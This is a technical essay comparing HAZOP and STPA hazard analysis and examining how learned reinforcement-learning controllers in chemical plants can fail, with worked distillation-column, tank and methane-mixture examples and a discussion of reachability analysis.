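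The process was the CO2 removal system of a fertiliser plant, with both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team, led by facilitators with decades of experience, studied it before the plant started up. The team also used a method similar to LOPA, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The study produced 436 actions, most about matters such as interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and "no flow".

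The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP had not identified the requirement that the seal gas supply valve close when the methanator trips. A methanator is a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, and seal gas keeps process gas from leaking past a seal. A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before start-up and without knowing about the fire. According to Leveson, this team identified the causes and corrective actions that the company had learned about from the accident. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

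That is an impressive result for one plant, but there are reasons not to generalise from it. Leveson created STPA, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the comparison, wrote the STPA handbook with her. The difference in team size and time favours STPA on cost, but it also means the method was not the only thing that varied. The STPA team was less familiar with the system and could put specific questions to people who knew it. Outsiders who have to ask how something works may notice gaps that experts overlook, whichever method they use.

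The comparison also used a plant where the HAZOP was already known to have missed the cause of the fire, so on that point STPA could match or beat the HAZOP but not do worse. A fair test in the other direction would need a plant where an STPA was done first and an accident then exposed something it had missed. Leveson does not give a number of STPA recommendations to compare with the 436 actions, or say whether the HAZOP found serious hazards that the STPA team missed.

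A second method often finds something the first missed, even when no computers are involved. Broomfield cites a 1989 study by Suokas and Rouhiainen of the storage and handling of sulphur dioxide and ammonia. HAZOP found 77 contributors to possible accidents there, and two other techniques, neither of them STPA, found another 23.

The two methods gave more similar results in a comparison from outside the process industry. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA and HAZOP to a design for driverless vehicles that move containers around a port. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, in about the same time and from the same description of the system. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, including commands that came late or in the wrong order. This is not surprising, because STPA analysts check whether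 a command is missing, unsafe, mistimed or of the wrong duration, and HAZOP guide words such as "early" and "late" prompt similar checks.

Heikkilä and colleagues did find one clear difference between HAZOP and STPA, which agrees with Leveson's argument. HAZOP doesn't help a team when the design intent itself is unsafe, whereas STPA can deal with a system that works as designed and still causes harm. They also note that the STPA handbook gives no direct references for its claim that the method has always found everything older methods found, and more. Their own test was small, and they had no accident to check the answers against.

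### Does a HAZOP need to know why the output is wrong?

Defenders of HAZOP can answer much of this with the black-box assumption, under which the reason for a wrong output doesn't matter. To test that answer, the table groups the eleven things that, by Leveson's account, the fertiliser-plant HAZOP did not adequately consider.

| What the HAZOP did not adequately consider | Does it help to assume that any output could be wrong? |
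|---|---|
| Missing or unsafe logic; weaknesses in the intended design of the automation | Mostly, if the fault ends in a wrong valve position and the team looks at the right operating state |
| Safety-critical functions missing from the design | No, because there may be no output on the drawing to suppose wrong |
| Interactions between controllers; conflicting commands | Partly, because a row normally changes one output and leaves the rest alone |
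| Missing feedback; operators' wrong assumptions; confusing automation; gaps in procedures and training; untested beliefs about what operators will do | No, because these determine whether the operator works as a safeguard |
| Common causes that defeat redundancy | No, because they determine whether several protections are lost together |

The answer works best for faults in the program itself, the causes that started the argument. It does not help with the last two rows, which make up six of the eleven items. Those rows concern the safeguard column of the worksheet, where a team that has assumed the worst about every valve can still rely on an operator who cannot see the problem.

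Even in the first row, a team has to consider a wrong output at the particular time when it matters. The seal-gas valve is presumably meant to be open while the methanator is running, so "valve stays open" describes normal operation, and a team working through the usual deviations has no reason to write it down. After a trip, the same valve position helps to cause a fire. A team that started from the valve would have to combine a methanator trip with a valve that did not close. Many teams would exclude this as two failures at once, even though the valve was doing what its designers had specified. To find the problem, the team would have to treat the tripped methanator as a separate operating state and ask whether every nearby valve should be open or shut in that state.

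## How do learned controllers go wrong?

A learned controller can give a harmful output while its computer and valves work normally. The usual reasons are conditions that the training did not cover, a bad sensor reading that reaches every output, a plant that has changed, a reward that favours running close to a limit, and a retrained version that behaves differently from the old one. A PID controller shares some of these weaknesses, and with a bad sensor it can do worse. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Reports from the few plants that use learned controllers describe no trouble, but most are by companies that sell or use the controllers.

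### Conditions outside the training data

Training shapes a network's outputs only for conditions similar to the training examples. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate. Suppose the training covered feed temperatures between 60 and 80 °C, and the column needs 0.5% more steam for each degree below 70 °C (the numbers are invented). The column needs 5% more steam at 60 °C, and 12.5% more if the feed arrives at 45 °C on a very cold night. Many networks contain functions that level off for large inputs, so this one might still add only about 5% at 45 °C. The column then cools, and light component leaves with the bottom product. The steam valve is at an ordinary opening and still moves a little, so "high", "low" and "frozen" all describe it badly.

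A PID controller on the column's lower temperature does not rely on training data. When the reading is below the setpoint, it keeps adding steam until the temperature recovers or the valve is fully open. Its tuning may be poor for such a cold feed, but it still moves the valve in the right direction unless the process gain has changed sign.

Engineers can't always fix this by collecting more data. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, point out that chemical plants often cannot supply enough experimental data, and that generating it with detailed models can take too much computation. Plant records probably contain the least data on flooding and overpressure, where a HAZOP team most needs it, because operators work hard to avoid those conditions.

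*Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists poor resilience to disturbances and noise absent from training among the main obstacles to using these controllers in the real world. Errors can also compound, because each output changes the conditions in which the controller calculates the next one. Yokogawa claims that its algorithm can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", and a HAZOP team would need to know what that extent is.

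### One bad temperature reading, two wrong flows

Suppose the learned controller on the column reads the temperatures of an upper tray and a lower tray. An engineer can approximate the network near normal operation by changing each input slightly in turn and recording how the outputs change. The result might look like this, with temperatures in °C above normal and flows in percent of normal. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

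change in reflux = 2.0 × (upper reading) − 1.5 × (lower reading)

change in steam = 1.5 × (upper reading) − 2.0 × (lower reading)

The signs make sense for a healthy column. A hot upper tray means heavy component is reaching the top, so the controller adds reflux, and also steam to protect the bottom product from the extra liquid. A cold lower tray means light component is reaching the bottom, so the controller adds steam, and also reflux to protect the top product.

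Now the lower sensor starts to read 2 °C low, although nothing in the column has changed. At its next calculation, the controller raises reflux by 3.0% and steam by 4.0%.

The column then responds, and the readings change. To calculate these changes, the example uses the gains from the simulated column of Spielberg and colleagues, with three assumptions: one scaled unit is 1% of normal flow, boilup follows the steam, and a tray warms by 1 °C for each unit of light component it loses. The table compares the learned controller with two arrangements of PI loops, which are PID loops without the derivative part.

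| Arrangement | Reflux | Steam | True upper temperature | True lower temperature | Lower temperature on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, first move | +3.0% | +4.0% | normal | normal | 2.0 °C low |
| Learned controller, settled | +2.9% | +3.4% | 0.4 °C high | 0.6 °C high | 1.4 °C low |
| One PI loop on steam, reflux fixed | 0 | +1.8% | 1.6 °C high | 2.0 °C high | normal |
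| Two PI loops, settled on paper | +63% | +64% | normal | 2.0 °C high | normal |

A single PI loop moves only the steam, but it raises the true lower temperature by the full 2 °C and makes the faulty reading look normal. To catch the fault, an operator would have to notice that the upper temperature, which the screen shows correctly, is 1.6 °C high. This learned controller has no integral action, so it does not fully correct the faulty reading, which stays visibly low.

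Two PI loops do worst, because on this column each loop's correction undoes most of the other's. Each round of corrections is about 97% as large as the one before, and in theory the flows stop rising only when both are more than 60% above normal. A real column would flood long before that. A learned controller that also received the accumulated errors, and used them to bring both readings back to normal, would push the flows toward the same levels.

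So a sensor fault can spread to both flows under PID control too, but by a different route. With two PI loops, the error has to travel through the column, which takes time, and the piping and instrumentation diagram shows which sensor drives which valve. The learned controller moves both flows at once, and the diagram does not show by how much. A worksheet with a row for each valve would list two separate causes, even though one sensor made both flows wrong. A larger controller could spread the same fault to valves in several nodes.

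A stale reading can be worse than a biased one. Suppose a colder feed lowers the upper tray by 1.6 °C and the lower tray by 2 °C, but the lower reading is stuck at its normal value. The learned controller would increase steam by 1.6% if both readings were correct, but with the lower one stuck, it cuts steam by 2.4%. A PI loop using the stuck lower reading, with its setpoint at the normal value, would leave the steam unchanged.

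The straight-line version of the network may also understate the effect of a sensor fault. On this column, changes in reflux or steam move the two temperatures together, with the upper tray moving about 0.8 °C for each degree at the lower one. The training data may therefore never have included a drop in the lower temperature alone. A sensor fault can produce that reading, taking the network outside its training data even though the column is still in familiar conditions.

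### A plant that has changed since training

Heat exchangers foul, valves wear, and catalysts lose activity. If the steam valve at 50% open delivered 1,000 kW through a clean reboiler, it might deliver 800 kW through a fouled one. A PI loop on the lower temperature keeps opening the valve until the temperature is right, which happens at 62.5% if the heat is proportional to the opening. It needs no information about the fouling. (It also conceals the fouling, until one day the valve has no travel left.)

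A learned controller that gives a fixed response to each set of readings will add some steam as the column cools, but the temperature usually settles before it has fully recovered. Even without fouling, a small error can remain. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a network learned to control a simulated stirred reactor from examples of good control. A small error remained after the reactor settled, which the paper describes as acceptable.

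Putting the network inside a PI loop does not necessarily solve this. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stirred reactor in which a network calculates a recommended valve opening from two temperatures, and a PI loop drives the difference between the actual and recommended openings to zero. The method scored an average reward of −0.84 (closer to zero is better), against −3.23 for a conventional optimiser that held a fixed temperature setpoint. But if the plant has changed and the recommendation is wrong, the loop drives the valve to the wrong opening, just as a flow loop holds a wrong setpoint.

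The evidence from real plants is hard to interpret. When ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR plant, adopted its column controller in 2023, Yokogawa reported that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or Yokogawa may have used "the same AI control model" to mean the same general model with adjustments. It is therefore unclear whether the network coped with a changed plant or engineers replaced it.

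### A reward for running close to a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize a reward chosen by engineers, and that reward can leave out things they care about. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used a generic simulator called the Industrial Benchmark, in which the controller must bring a process variable to a setpoint, say from 50 to 70, while limiting energy use and wear. The simulator's original reward counted only energy and wear, which encouraged the controller to do nothing. A reward that counted only the distance from the setpoint encouraged violent swings, because it did not penalize energy use or wear. Gu and colleagues had to combine all three terms and scale them before training worked.

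Their best controller then held one output at the bottom of its range and another at the top, because those positions used the least energy and caused the least wear. A HAZOP worksheet would list these positions as "fails low" and "fails high", but they were normal for this controller, so an alarm for "output at its limit" would stay on during normal operation.

A reward function can also give too little weight to the upsets that a HAZOP examines. The stirred-reactor study that put a network inside a PI loop aims for good steady operation, so it multiplies the reward by a factor that grows during each run. By its formula, an error halfway through a run counts only about 8% as much as the same error at the end, and an error a quarter of the way through counts less than 2% as much. This weighting suits the study's purpose, but if someone reused it for a controller that had to handle upsets,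 a large early excursion would reduce the total reward very little.

In the column example, suppose flooding starts when steam is 5% above normal. The reward rises with the purity of the bottom product, and a penalty is subtracted only when the simulated column floods. If the disturbances in the simulator are mild, the controller might learn to run steam at 3% above normal. If the steam valve then drifts open and adds 1% a minute, the column floods in two minutes instead of five. The sensor fault from the earlier example, which adds 3.4%, would now flood the column too, although it would not have done so from the normal rate.

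A PID loop stays at the setpoint that engineers chose, with whatever margin they left. Conventional advanced process control also reduces that margin somewhat, and Yokogawa (2022) describes operating closer to limits as one of its benefits. But engineers normally write those limits into the controller, and a HAZOP team can ask to see them. Someone has to run a learned controller to find a margin that emerged from training.

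### A new version that looks like the old one

Engineers may retrain a controller to follow changes in the plant or to improve on the last version. Gu and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on chance. They trained each of three algorithms 50 times from scratch with the same simulator and reward, so the runs differed mainly in their random starting weights and random exploration. TD3, the most successful algorithm, produced two clearly separate groups of controllers, one that solved the problem and one that failed badly. One of the failed controllers drove the process variable to 100 when the setpoint was 70.

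An ordinary PI controller reached the setpoint reliably but used more energy, for a total reward of −291.56 against −204.92 for the best learned one. Gu and colleagues then fixed two outputs at the values the best network had found and gave the third to a retuned PI controller, which scored −203.46. (Liveline Technologies, an industrial-AI company, paid for the work and employs the researchers.)

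Any sensible acceptance test would reject a controller that settles at 100 instead of 70. A version that passes the tests and still behaves differently in a fault is harder to find. Suppose retraining gives the column controller these new numbers, again illustrative:

change in reflux = 4.0 × (upper reading) − 3.1 × (lower reading)

change in steam = 3.5 × (upper reading) − 3.6 × (lower reading)

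In ordinary operation, the upper temperature moves about 0.8 °C for each degree at the lower tray. The old and new versions of the controller then respond the same way, adding 0.1% reflux and cutting steam by 0.8% for each degree the lower tray warms, so past plant data would show hardly any difference between them. But when the lower sensor reads 2 °C low, the new version first raises reflux by 6.2% and steam by 7.2%, about twice as much as the old one. After the column has responded, steam is still 6.2% above normal. If flooding begins at 5%, this sensor fault floods the column under the new version but not under the old one.

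Retraining a network can change how every output depends on every input, so a HAZOP row based on the old version's responses may no longer hold. Retuning a PI loop can also go badly wrong, for instance by making it oscillate, but it changes only two numbers, which an engineer can read before and after, and the loop still has one sensor and one valve.

Staff at the ENEOS plant told Yokogawa in an interview that they were building another version of the controller and could return to the current one if the new one did not work. Keeping the old version is a good precaution, but it helps only if someone notices that the new one is at fault.

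### Tests with injected faults

Engineers can find differences like this before they appear in a plant by injecting faults in a simulator. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEPLOY-RL* to develop a test of whether a trained controller is safe to use. One simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 12 adjustable ones. They ran it for 48 simulated hours at a time with its 21 built-in disturbances, and added noise and sticking valves. The other was a model of a paper machine with 18 sensors and three actuators, to which they added noise, delays and drift.

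Each run receives a score of up to 1, which falls if the controller breaks constraints, has very bad worst cases or recovers slowly. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, so it can break a constraint briefly and still pass. A controller counts as unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail. The method concentrates its simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and uses about 152 simulations per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for other methods. It then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

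Of the controllers this method approved, 4.4% (about one in 23) were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers.

The 5% threshold can also hide the faults a HAZOP team most wants to find. Jang and colleagues assume that 70% of conditions are normal and 30% are stressed. If the stressed share were spread evenly over the 21 Tennessee Eastman disturbances, each would make up 1.4% of the runs. A controller could then fail in every run involving any of three disturbances, or 4.3% of all runs, and still count as safe. Their statistical guarantee also holds only for the mix of conditions that the engineers specify beforehand, so it doesn't cover a disturbance nobody thought of.

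*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) also uses the Tennessee Eastman process, but it tests language models rather than a trained controller. Its 13 disturbance scenarios include no artificial sensor or actuator faults. Before testing any language model, the researchers ran every scenario under ordinary control, which stayed within the constraints in five of them. In those five, the correct response was to leave the plant alone. A fault test for a learned controller needs a similar comparison to show whether the fault or the controller caused the harm.

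A useful test for the column would bias one temperature sensor at a time, by several amounts, and record every output and the time to flooding. A HAZOP team cannot get that information from a pass rate averaged over thousands of mixed runs.

### What the plants report

The longest record comes from the ENEOS Materials column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which separates butadiene for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk about the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at a Yokogawa customer conference in 2026. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The controller directly sets two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes. For six months before it took over, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Sakura says that operators never had to take over during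 the 35-day test and that the column made no off-specification product. He says the controller has since worked for more than four years without "model-related problems".

Besides the interlocks, rule-based limits constrain the controller, and the plant's existing alarms remain active. Operators can stop the controller and return to ordinary operation, which presumably means adjusting the two valves by hand again. Staff told Yokogawa in interviews that the controller sometimes moves the valves in ways that people would never think of, and that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop it. Before the test, engineers also compared the controller with past operating data, including periods "when problems occurred", but Yokogawa's announcement does not describe what the controller did in those periods.

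Much less is public about the learned controllers for acid gas removal at Fadhili. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Engineers introduced the controllers in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live adds that the team first tested the controllers on a wide range of simulated disturbances. Neither account lists the valves the controllers can move or explains what takes over if a controller stops.

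Companies use the word "AI" loosely. In a release, Rockwell Automation (2026) applies it to an application by Actemium that chooses which compressors, condensers and evaporators to run at a frozen-chip producer, and credits the application with a 17% gain in energy efficiency. Rockwell mentions continuous ranking of equipment by energy use, but does not say whether the application learned anything from data or what the fallback is. A HAZOP team would need to know both before it could decide which of the mechanisms above applied.

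Learned control may soon be much more common. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with built-in support for AI control (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), which software wrote and nobody reviewed before publication, says that the learned controller runs in the same control station as the ordinary loops. If so, a fault in that station could disable both the learned controller and the loops meant to replace it.

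According to the same article, the new version can also estimate product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. An estimate based on the temperature reading that is 2 °C low would also be wrong, so it would be a poor check on the sensor.

None of these accounts describes an incident caused by a learned controller, and none includes a log of trips, takeovers and near misses that an outsider could check. If Sakura's account is right, the Yokkaichi controller does not go wrong every month, but four years is too short to show much more than that. A controller that caused a serious error once every ten years on average, the usual LOPA figure for a control loop, would have a 67% chance of running for four years without one. A controller that caused one every two years on average would still have a 14% chance.

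With no failures in four years, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.75 a year. Lowering that limit to 0.1 a year would take about 30 failure-free years with the same controller, and Yokkaichi has already changed versions at least once.

A lack of reported failures can also result from the way plants record events. If a learned controller pushes a column towards flooding and an interlock shuts off the steam, the plant may log only "high pressure trip", without the controller's role. HSE's older incident records had the same gap.

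## Is any output within the actuator limits really the worst case?

It is, if the team considers every combination of outputs and every position between the limits. But HAZOP teams usually move only one output at a time and hold it at an extreme. This misses the worst case when a middle position is the dangerous one, or when two wrong outputs together do more harm than either does alone.

### Why the controller's internals might not matter

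The best defence of the black-box assumption is that a controller can affect the plant only through the valves, pumps and heaters it controls, and each of these can deliver only a limited range. If the plant stays safe for everything they can deliver, in any order and from any state the plant may be in, then no controller can make it unsafe, whether the outputs come from a PID loop, a neural network or a random number generator. In that case, the team doesn't need to know why a learned controller went wrong, or to repeat the analysis when engineers retrain the network.

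Security researchers use the same argument because they can't predict what an attacker will do. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Methodology for the Identification of Major Accidents*, assume that an attacker has taken over both the BPCS and the SIS and can send "any instruction" to the plant. They work backwards from an event, such as a release of gas, to the valve movements that would cause it. Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, express the idea mathematically. Their model covers any attack that ends in a wrong input to the plant.

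A learned controller has access to less of the plant than this attacker. It normally can't move the SIS valves or silence an alarm, so a team can assume that it may send any output to its own valves but that the SIS still works. In the oil and gas separation plant that Iaiani and colleagues examined, an attacker could overpressure the vessels only by shutting an SIS valve, which a learned controller in the BPCS could not do by itself.

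The argument covers only what the valves can do. A pipe can leak whatever the controller does, and Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system* that manipulating the control system cannot produce some abnormal states. The causes of these events still need their own rows in the HAZOP worksheet.

Few plants would pass the test without safeguards. A column with its steam valve fully open and its condenser cooling shut off would probably overpressure. A weaker, more useful version of the claim is that for every output the valves can deliver, either the plant stays safe or a safeguard independent of the controller acts in time.

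### One output at a time

An ordinary worksheet puts one output at an extreme in each row, so it checks much less than any output within the actuator limits. Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues (2024), in *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes*, call this considering "one failure at a time" and accept that teams need it to limit time and cost. They object that it ignores combinations of causes and the size of each cause. *Toward HAZOP 4.0 Approach for Managing the Complexities* says that incident investigations trace almost all major accidents to multiple failures or domino effects. That is a sweeping claim, and several unrelated failures are different from one controller moving several valves wrongly.

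The settling tank with 30 m³ of spare volume shows how much a joint error can matter. As before, 40 m³ an hour normally enters and leaves, and the inlet valve can pass up to 70. Suppose the outlet valve can also shut completely.

| Inlet valve | Outlet valve | Time until the tank overfills |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Normal | 60 minutes |
| Normal | Shut | 45 minutes |
| Fully open | Shut | 26 minutes |

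Suppose an operator needs half an hour to notice the rising level, walk to the tank and close a manual valve. That is fast enough to make the operator a good safeguard for both of the usual rows, but too slow for the third. If one controller sets both valves, one wrong calculation is enough to cause the failure in the third row.

### When the extremes are enough

For this tank, the team can at least ignore the middle valve positions, because more inflow or less outflow always fills the tank faster, whatever the other valve's position. In general, checking the extremes is enough if raising any given output either always increases the danger or always reduces it, whatever the other outputs are. The worst case is then the single combination with every output at its more dangerous extreme.

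Mathematicians call a system with this property monotone. *Monotone Control Systems* defines it for systems with inputs. Compare two runs of the same plant. If the first starts with every variable at least as high as in the second, and its inputs are never lower, then its variables never fall below those of the second run. The definition allows inputs that change over time, so an inlet valve that swings open and shut can't fill the tank sooner than one that stays open. (Oscillation can do harm in other ways, which need separate treatment.)

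The worst case is also at a corner under the weaker condition that the danger only rises or only falls as one output moves and the others stay fixed. The direction may depend on where the others are. For example, opening a valve between two vessels raises the pressure in the first if the second is at a higher pressure, and lowers it otherwise. From any combination of outputs, the team can move each output in turn to its worse end without making the situation safer, so it always finishes at a corner. It can't know in advance which corner is worst, so it has to check them all, and two outputs give four corners.

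### A dangerous position in the middle

Methane burns in air at concentrations between about 5% and 15%. Suppose a valve can add up to 40 units of methane to a steady 60 units of air, in proportion to its opening.

| Valve opening | Methane flow | Methane in the mixture | Can it burn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | No, no fuel |
| 8% | 3.2 | 5.1% | Yes |
| 15% | 6 | 9.1% | Yes |
| 26% | 10.4 | 14.8% | Yes |
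| 100% | 40 | 40% | No, too rich |

The mixture in the pipe can ignite when the valve is between about 8% and 26% open, but not when it is fully open or fully closed. A worksheet that lists only "valve fails open" and "valve fails closed" could therefore be correct on both entries and still miss the hazard.

The methane concentration rises steadily with the valve opening, but the danger lies in a band in the middle. The team could have found the problem from the same two extremes by asking whether the range of possible concentrations between them, 0% to 40%, includes the flammable band.

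An experienced team might also catch it in other ways. The guide word "less" leads the team to consider reduced flow as well as no flow. A valve that takes 20 seconds to go from shut to fully open keeps the mixture in the flammable band for nearly four of them, and a rich mixture that leaks into the air becomes flammable as it dilutes. But a learned controller that settled at 15% open could hold the mixture at 9% for hours, leaving far more time for a spark to ignite it.

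*Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study* (Danko, Janošovský and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case in a simulated stirred reactor, where propylene oxide and water form propylene glycol. The reaction gives off heat, and a cooling jacket keeps the reactor at 86 °C. Above 97 °C, much of the mixture would evaporate. With the cooling water fixed and no controller acting, 66% more propylene oxide made the temperature oscillate. With 120% more, the reactor settled at a lower temperature than normal, presumably because so much cold feed nearly stopped the reaction. A team that tested only the larger increase would conclude that extra feed cools the reactor.

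The order changed when Danko and colleagues added a PI controller on the cooling water. The controller handled the 66% increase but made the 120% increase and a 17% reduction worse. *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification* (Danko, Janošovský and colleagues, 2019) includes a HAZOP table for the same reactor. The 17% reduction is the smallest of the four deviations tested but has the highest risk rating, and its consequences are permanent oscillation and overpressure. A row for "no feed" would not show this, since a reactor without feed soon runs out of reactants.

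The reactor was likely to have problems, and Danko and colleagues chose the four deviations because the stability of the process changes there. Their results therefore don't show how often a middle position is the worst one, but they give a team reason to ask about middle positions wherever a reaction releases heat.

### Two flows on one column

The distillation column needs a joint check for a different reason. Moving reflux and boilup by the same amount in opposite directions shifts the product compositions about twice as much as moving either flow alone, while moving both by that amount in the same direction hardly shifts the compositions. These results use the column gains that Spielberg and colleagues took from a much older model. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) lists those gains with reflux as the first input, as their signs require.

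The reason is a flow balance. Whatever condenses at the top and does not return as reflux leaves as top product. Per 100 units of feed, the model column has about 321 units of boilup and 271 of reflux, which leaves 50 for top product. Half the feed is light component, so 50 is about right.

Now suppose the controller increases reflux by half a unit and reduces boilup by half a unit. Each flow changes by less than 0.2%, but the top product falls to 49 units. At least one unit of light component must then leave in the 51 units of bottom product, so the light component there rises from 1% to at least 2% (2.1% using the linear gains).

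For larger moves, the flow balance is a better guide than the gains. The next table shows the effect of changing the flows by 10%, which is well within what most valves can deliver. It uses the model's assumptions that the feed is liquid and that condensing one unit of vapour boils up one unit of liquid.

| Reflux | Boilup | Top product | Bottom product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 50 | 50 |
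| Up 10% | Normal | 23 | 77 |
| Normal | Down 10% | 18 | 82 |
| Up 10% | Down 10% | None, 9 units short | 109 |
| Down 10% | Up 10% | 109 | None, 9 units short |
| Up 10% | Up 10% | 55 | 45 |

If only one flow is wrong, the column still makes both products, though one is badly off specification. If both are wrong in opposite directions, the column can return more reflux than it condenses, which empties the drum that supplies the reflux pump. If both errors are reversed, the reboiler evaporates more liquid than reaches it, runs dry and exposes its heating tubes. Feltoe's team recorded the same high-risk result for a low level. A HAZOP team using a worksheet with one row per flow could treat all of this as a quality problem.

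In the last row, both flows rise and the product rates barely change, but the column carries 10% more liquid and vapour and moves towards flooding. According to the linear gains, 30 more units of each flow would make both products about 0.4 percentage points purer, so an operator who watched only the product analysers would see an improvement.

The gains hold only for small moves. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle call their model "admittedly a very crude model of this strongly nonlinear plant". In *LV-Control of a High-Purity Distillation Column*, Skogestad and Morari (1988) recalculated the gains at a second operating point, where the top product was 55.5 units instead of 50. The effect of reflux on the top composition nearly doubled, from 0.878 to 1.604, while its effect on the bottom composition fell from 1.082 to about 0.019. The signs stayed the same, which mildly supports treating the compositions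 as monotone, but two operating points can't establish that for the whole range.

Even their detailed nonlinear model assumes that the amount of liquid on every tray stays constant, so the simulated column can't flood. This matters for a HAZOP because testing every possible output on the model would reveal no flooding. If a controller were trained on the model, its training would include no examples of flooding.

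### How many combinations there are

If each output can be low, normal or high, n outputs have 3ⁿ combinations, and one of these is normal operation. That leaves 3ⁿ − 1 abnormal cases.

| Outputs | One at a time, high or low | All outputs at an extreme | All abnormal combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 242 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,048 |

At five minutes a case, a team would finish the 20 ordinary rows for ten outputs in under two hours. The 59,048 combinations would take about 4,900 hours, or more than 800 six-hour days, and would still leave out the methane valve at 15% open. Using five positions per output instead of three would give almost ten million cases.

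Most of these cases are of no interest, because many valves have little effect on one another. Iaiani and colleagues avoid the count by starting from the harmful event and looking for the smallest set of valve movements that would cause it. Their example has five valves around two vessels at 65 bar, a slug catcher and a knock-out drum, which separate liquid from gas. They found three ways to cause serious harm:

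- If one shutdown valve closes, the pressure rises.
- If two control valves close together, the liquid level rises and liquid enters the gas line.
- If the same two control valves open fully together, the level falls and gas enters the liquid line.

A study of one valve at a time would find the first case. In the example from Iaiani and colleagues, separate controllers move the two control valves, so each of the other two cases seems to require two failures. A single learned controller on both valves could cause either case with one bad output. Those two cases also have less protection. The plant has alarms, a shutdown and relief valves against rising pressure, but Iaiani and colleagues list only high-level alarms against a rising level.

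A HAZOP team could borrow this approach without adopting the whole method. For each serious consequence already on the worksheet, the team would ask which of the controller's valves could contribute to it, then assume that they all do so at once. This adds one case per consequence and is enough wherever moving a valve further in the harmful direction never reduces the danger. It will miss consequences that nobody has thought of and dangers that occur only at intermediate valve positions. Iaiani and colleagues warn that an earlier safety study may also have dismissed some combinations as unlikely. Their likelihood under a learned controller depends on whether the team counts several wrong outputs as one failure.

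### Calculating everything the plant can reach

Engineers can also test the full claim by calculating the reachable set, which is all the states a plant can get into given its starting point and the limits on its inputs. If the set contains no dangerous state, the plant is safe under any controller.

As a simple example, suppose a vessel keeps 90% of any temperature deviation from one minute to the next, and each of two heaters can raise or lower the temperature by up to 1 °C a minute. If one heater is stuck at its limit, the deviation grows towards 10 °C, where the 10% lost each minute equals the 1 °C gained. If both are stuck at their limits in the same direction, it grows towards 20 °C. If a deviation of 15 °C is dangerous, the two heaters can endanger the vessel together but not individually.

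Real plants have many interacting variables, and *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) notes that the exact set of reachable states can rarely be calculated. Researchers therefore calculate a larger set that contains it. If the larger set includes no dangerous states, the plant is safe. If it does include one, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may not be able to reach that state.

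Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues use an ellipsoid for the larger set. They describe the plant with linear equations, put a separate limit on each input, and compute the smallest ellipsoid that their method can prove the plant's state will stay inside, whatever the allowed sequence of inputs. They define the dangerous states by thresholds, such as a vessel's pressure rating or a tank's capacity. Because the ellipsoid is smooth, the calculation also allows for inputs that the actuators can't deliver. With two inputs, for example, it allows for one at 1.41 times its limit while the other is zero.

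If the ellipsoid overlaps a dangerous state, the method can calculate tighter artificial limits that remove the overlap and restrict the plant as little as possible. In the two-input example, one limit falls by about 3% and the other by about 28%.

Their method assumes linear behaviour, but the column stops behaving linearly after small moves. The reachable set is also unbounded if the plant is unstable without control, because a controller that does nothing would let it run away. Tank levels have a milder version of this problem, since the level keeps rising until something stops it when more liquid enters than leaves. The calculation would confirm that the tank can overfill, which the team already knew, but the team needs the 26-minute figure.

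Interval methods use a box instead of an ellipsoid, with a lowest and highest value for each variable. *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019) explains that a monotone plant needs only two simulations, from opposite corners of the starting box, to bound everything in between. If the plant is not monotone, the software toolbox described in *TIRA* (2019) separates its behaviour into increasing and decreasing parts and bounds them together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that one simulation of a suitably enlarged system then gives the whole box, which is fast enough for some safety checks to run while a system operates.

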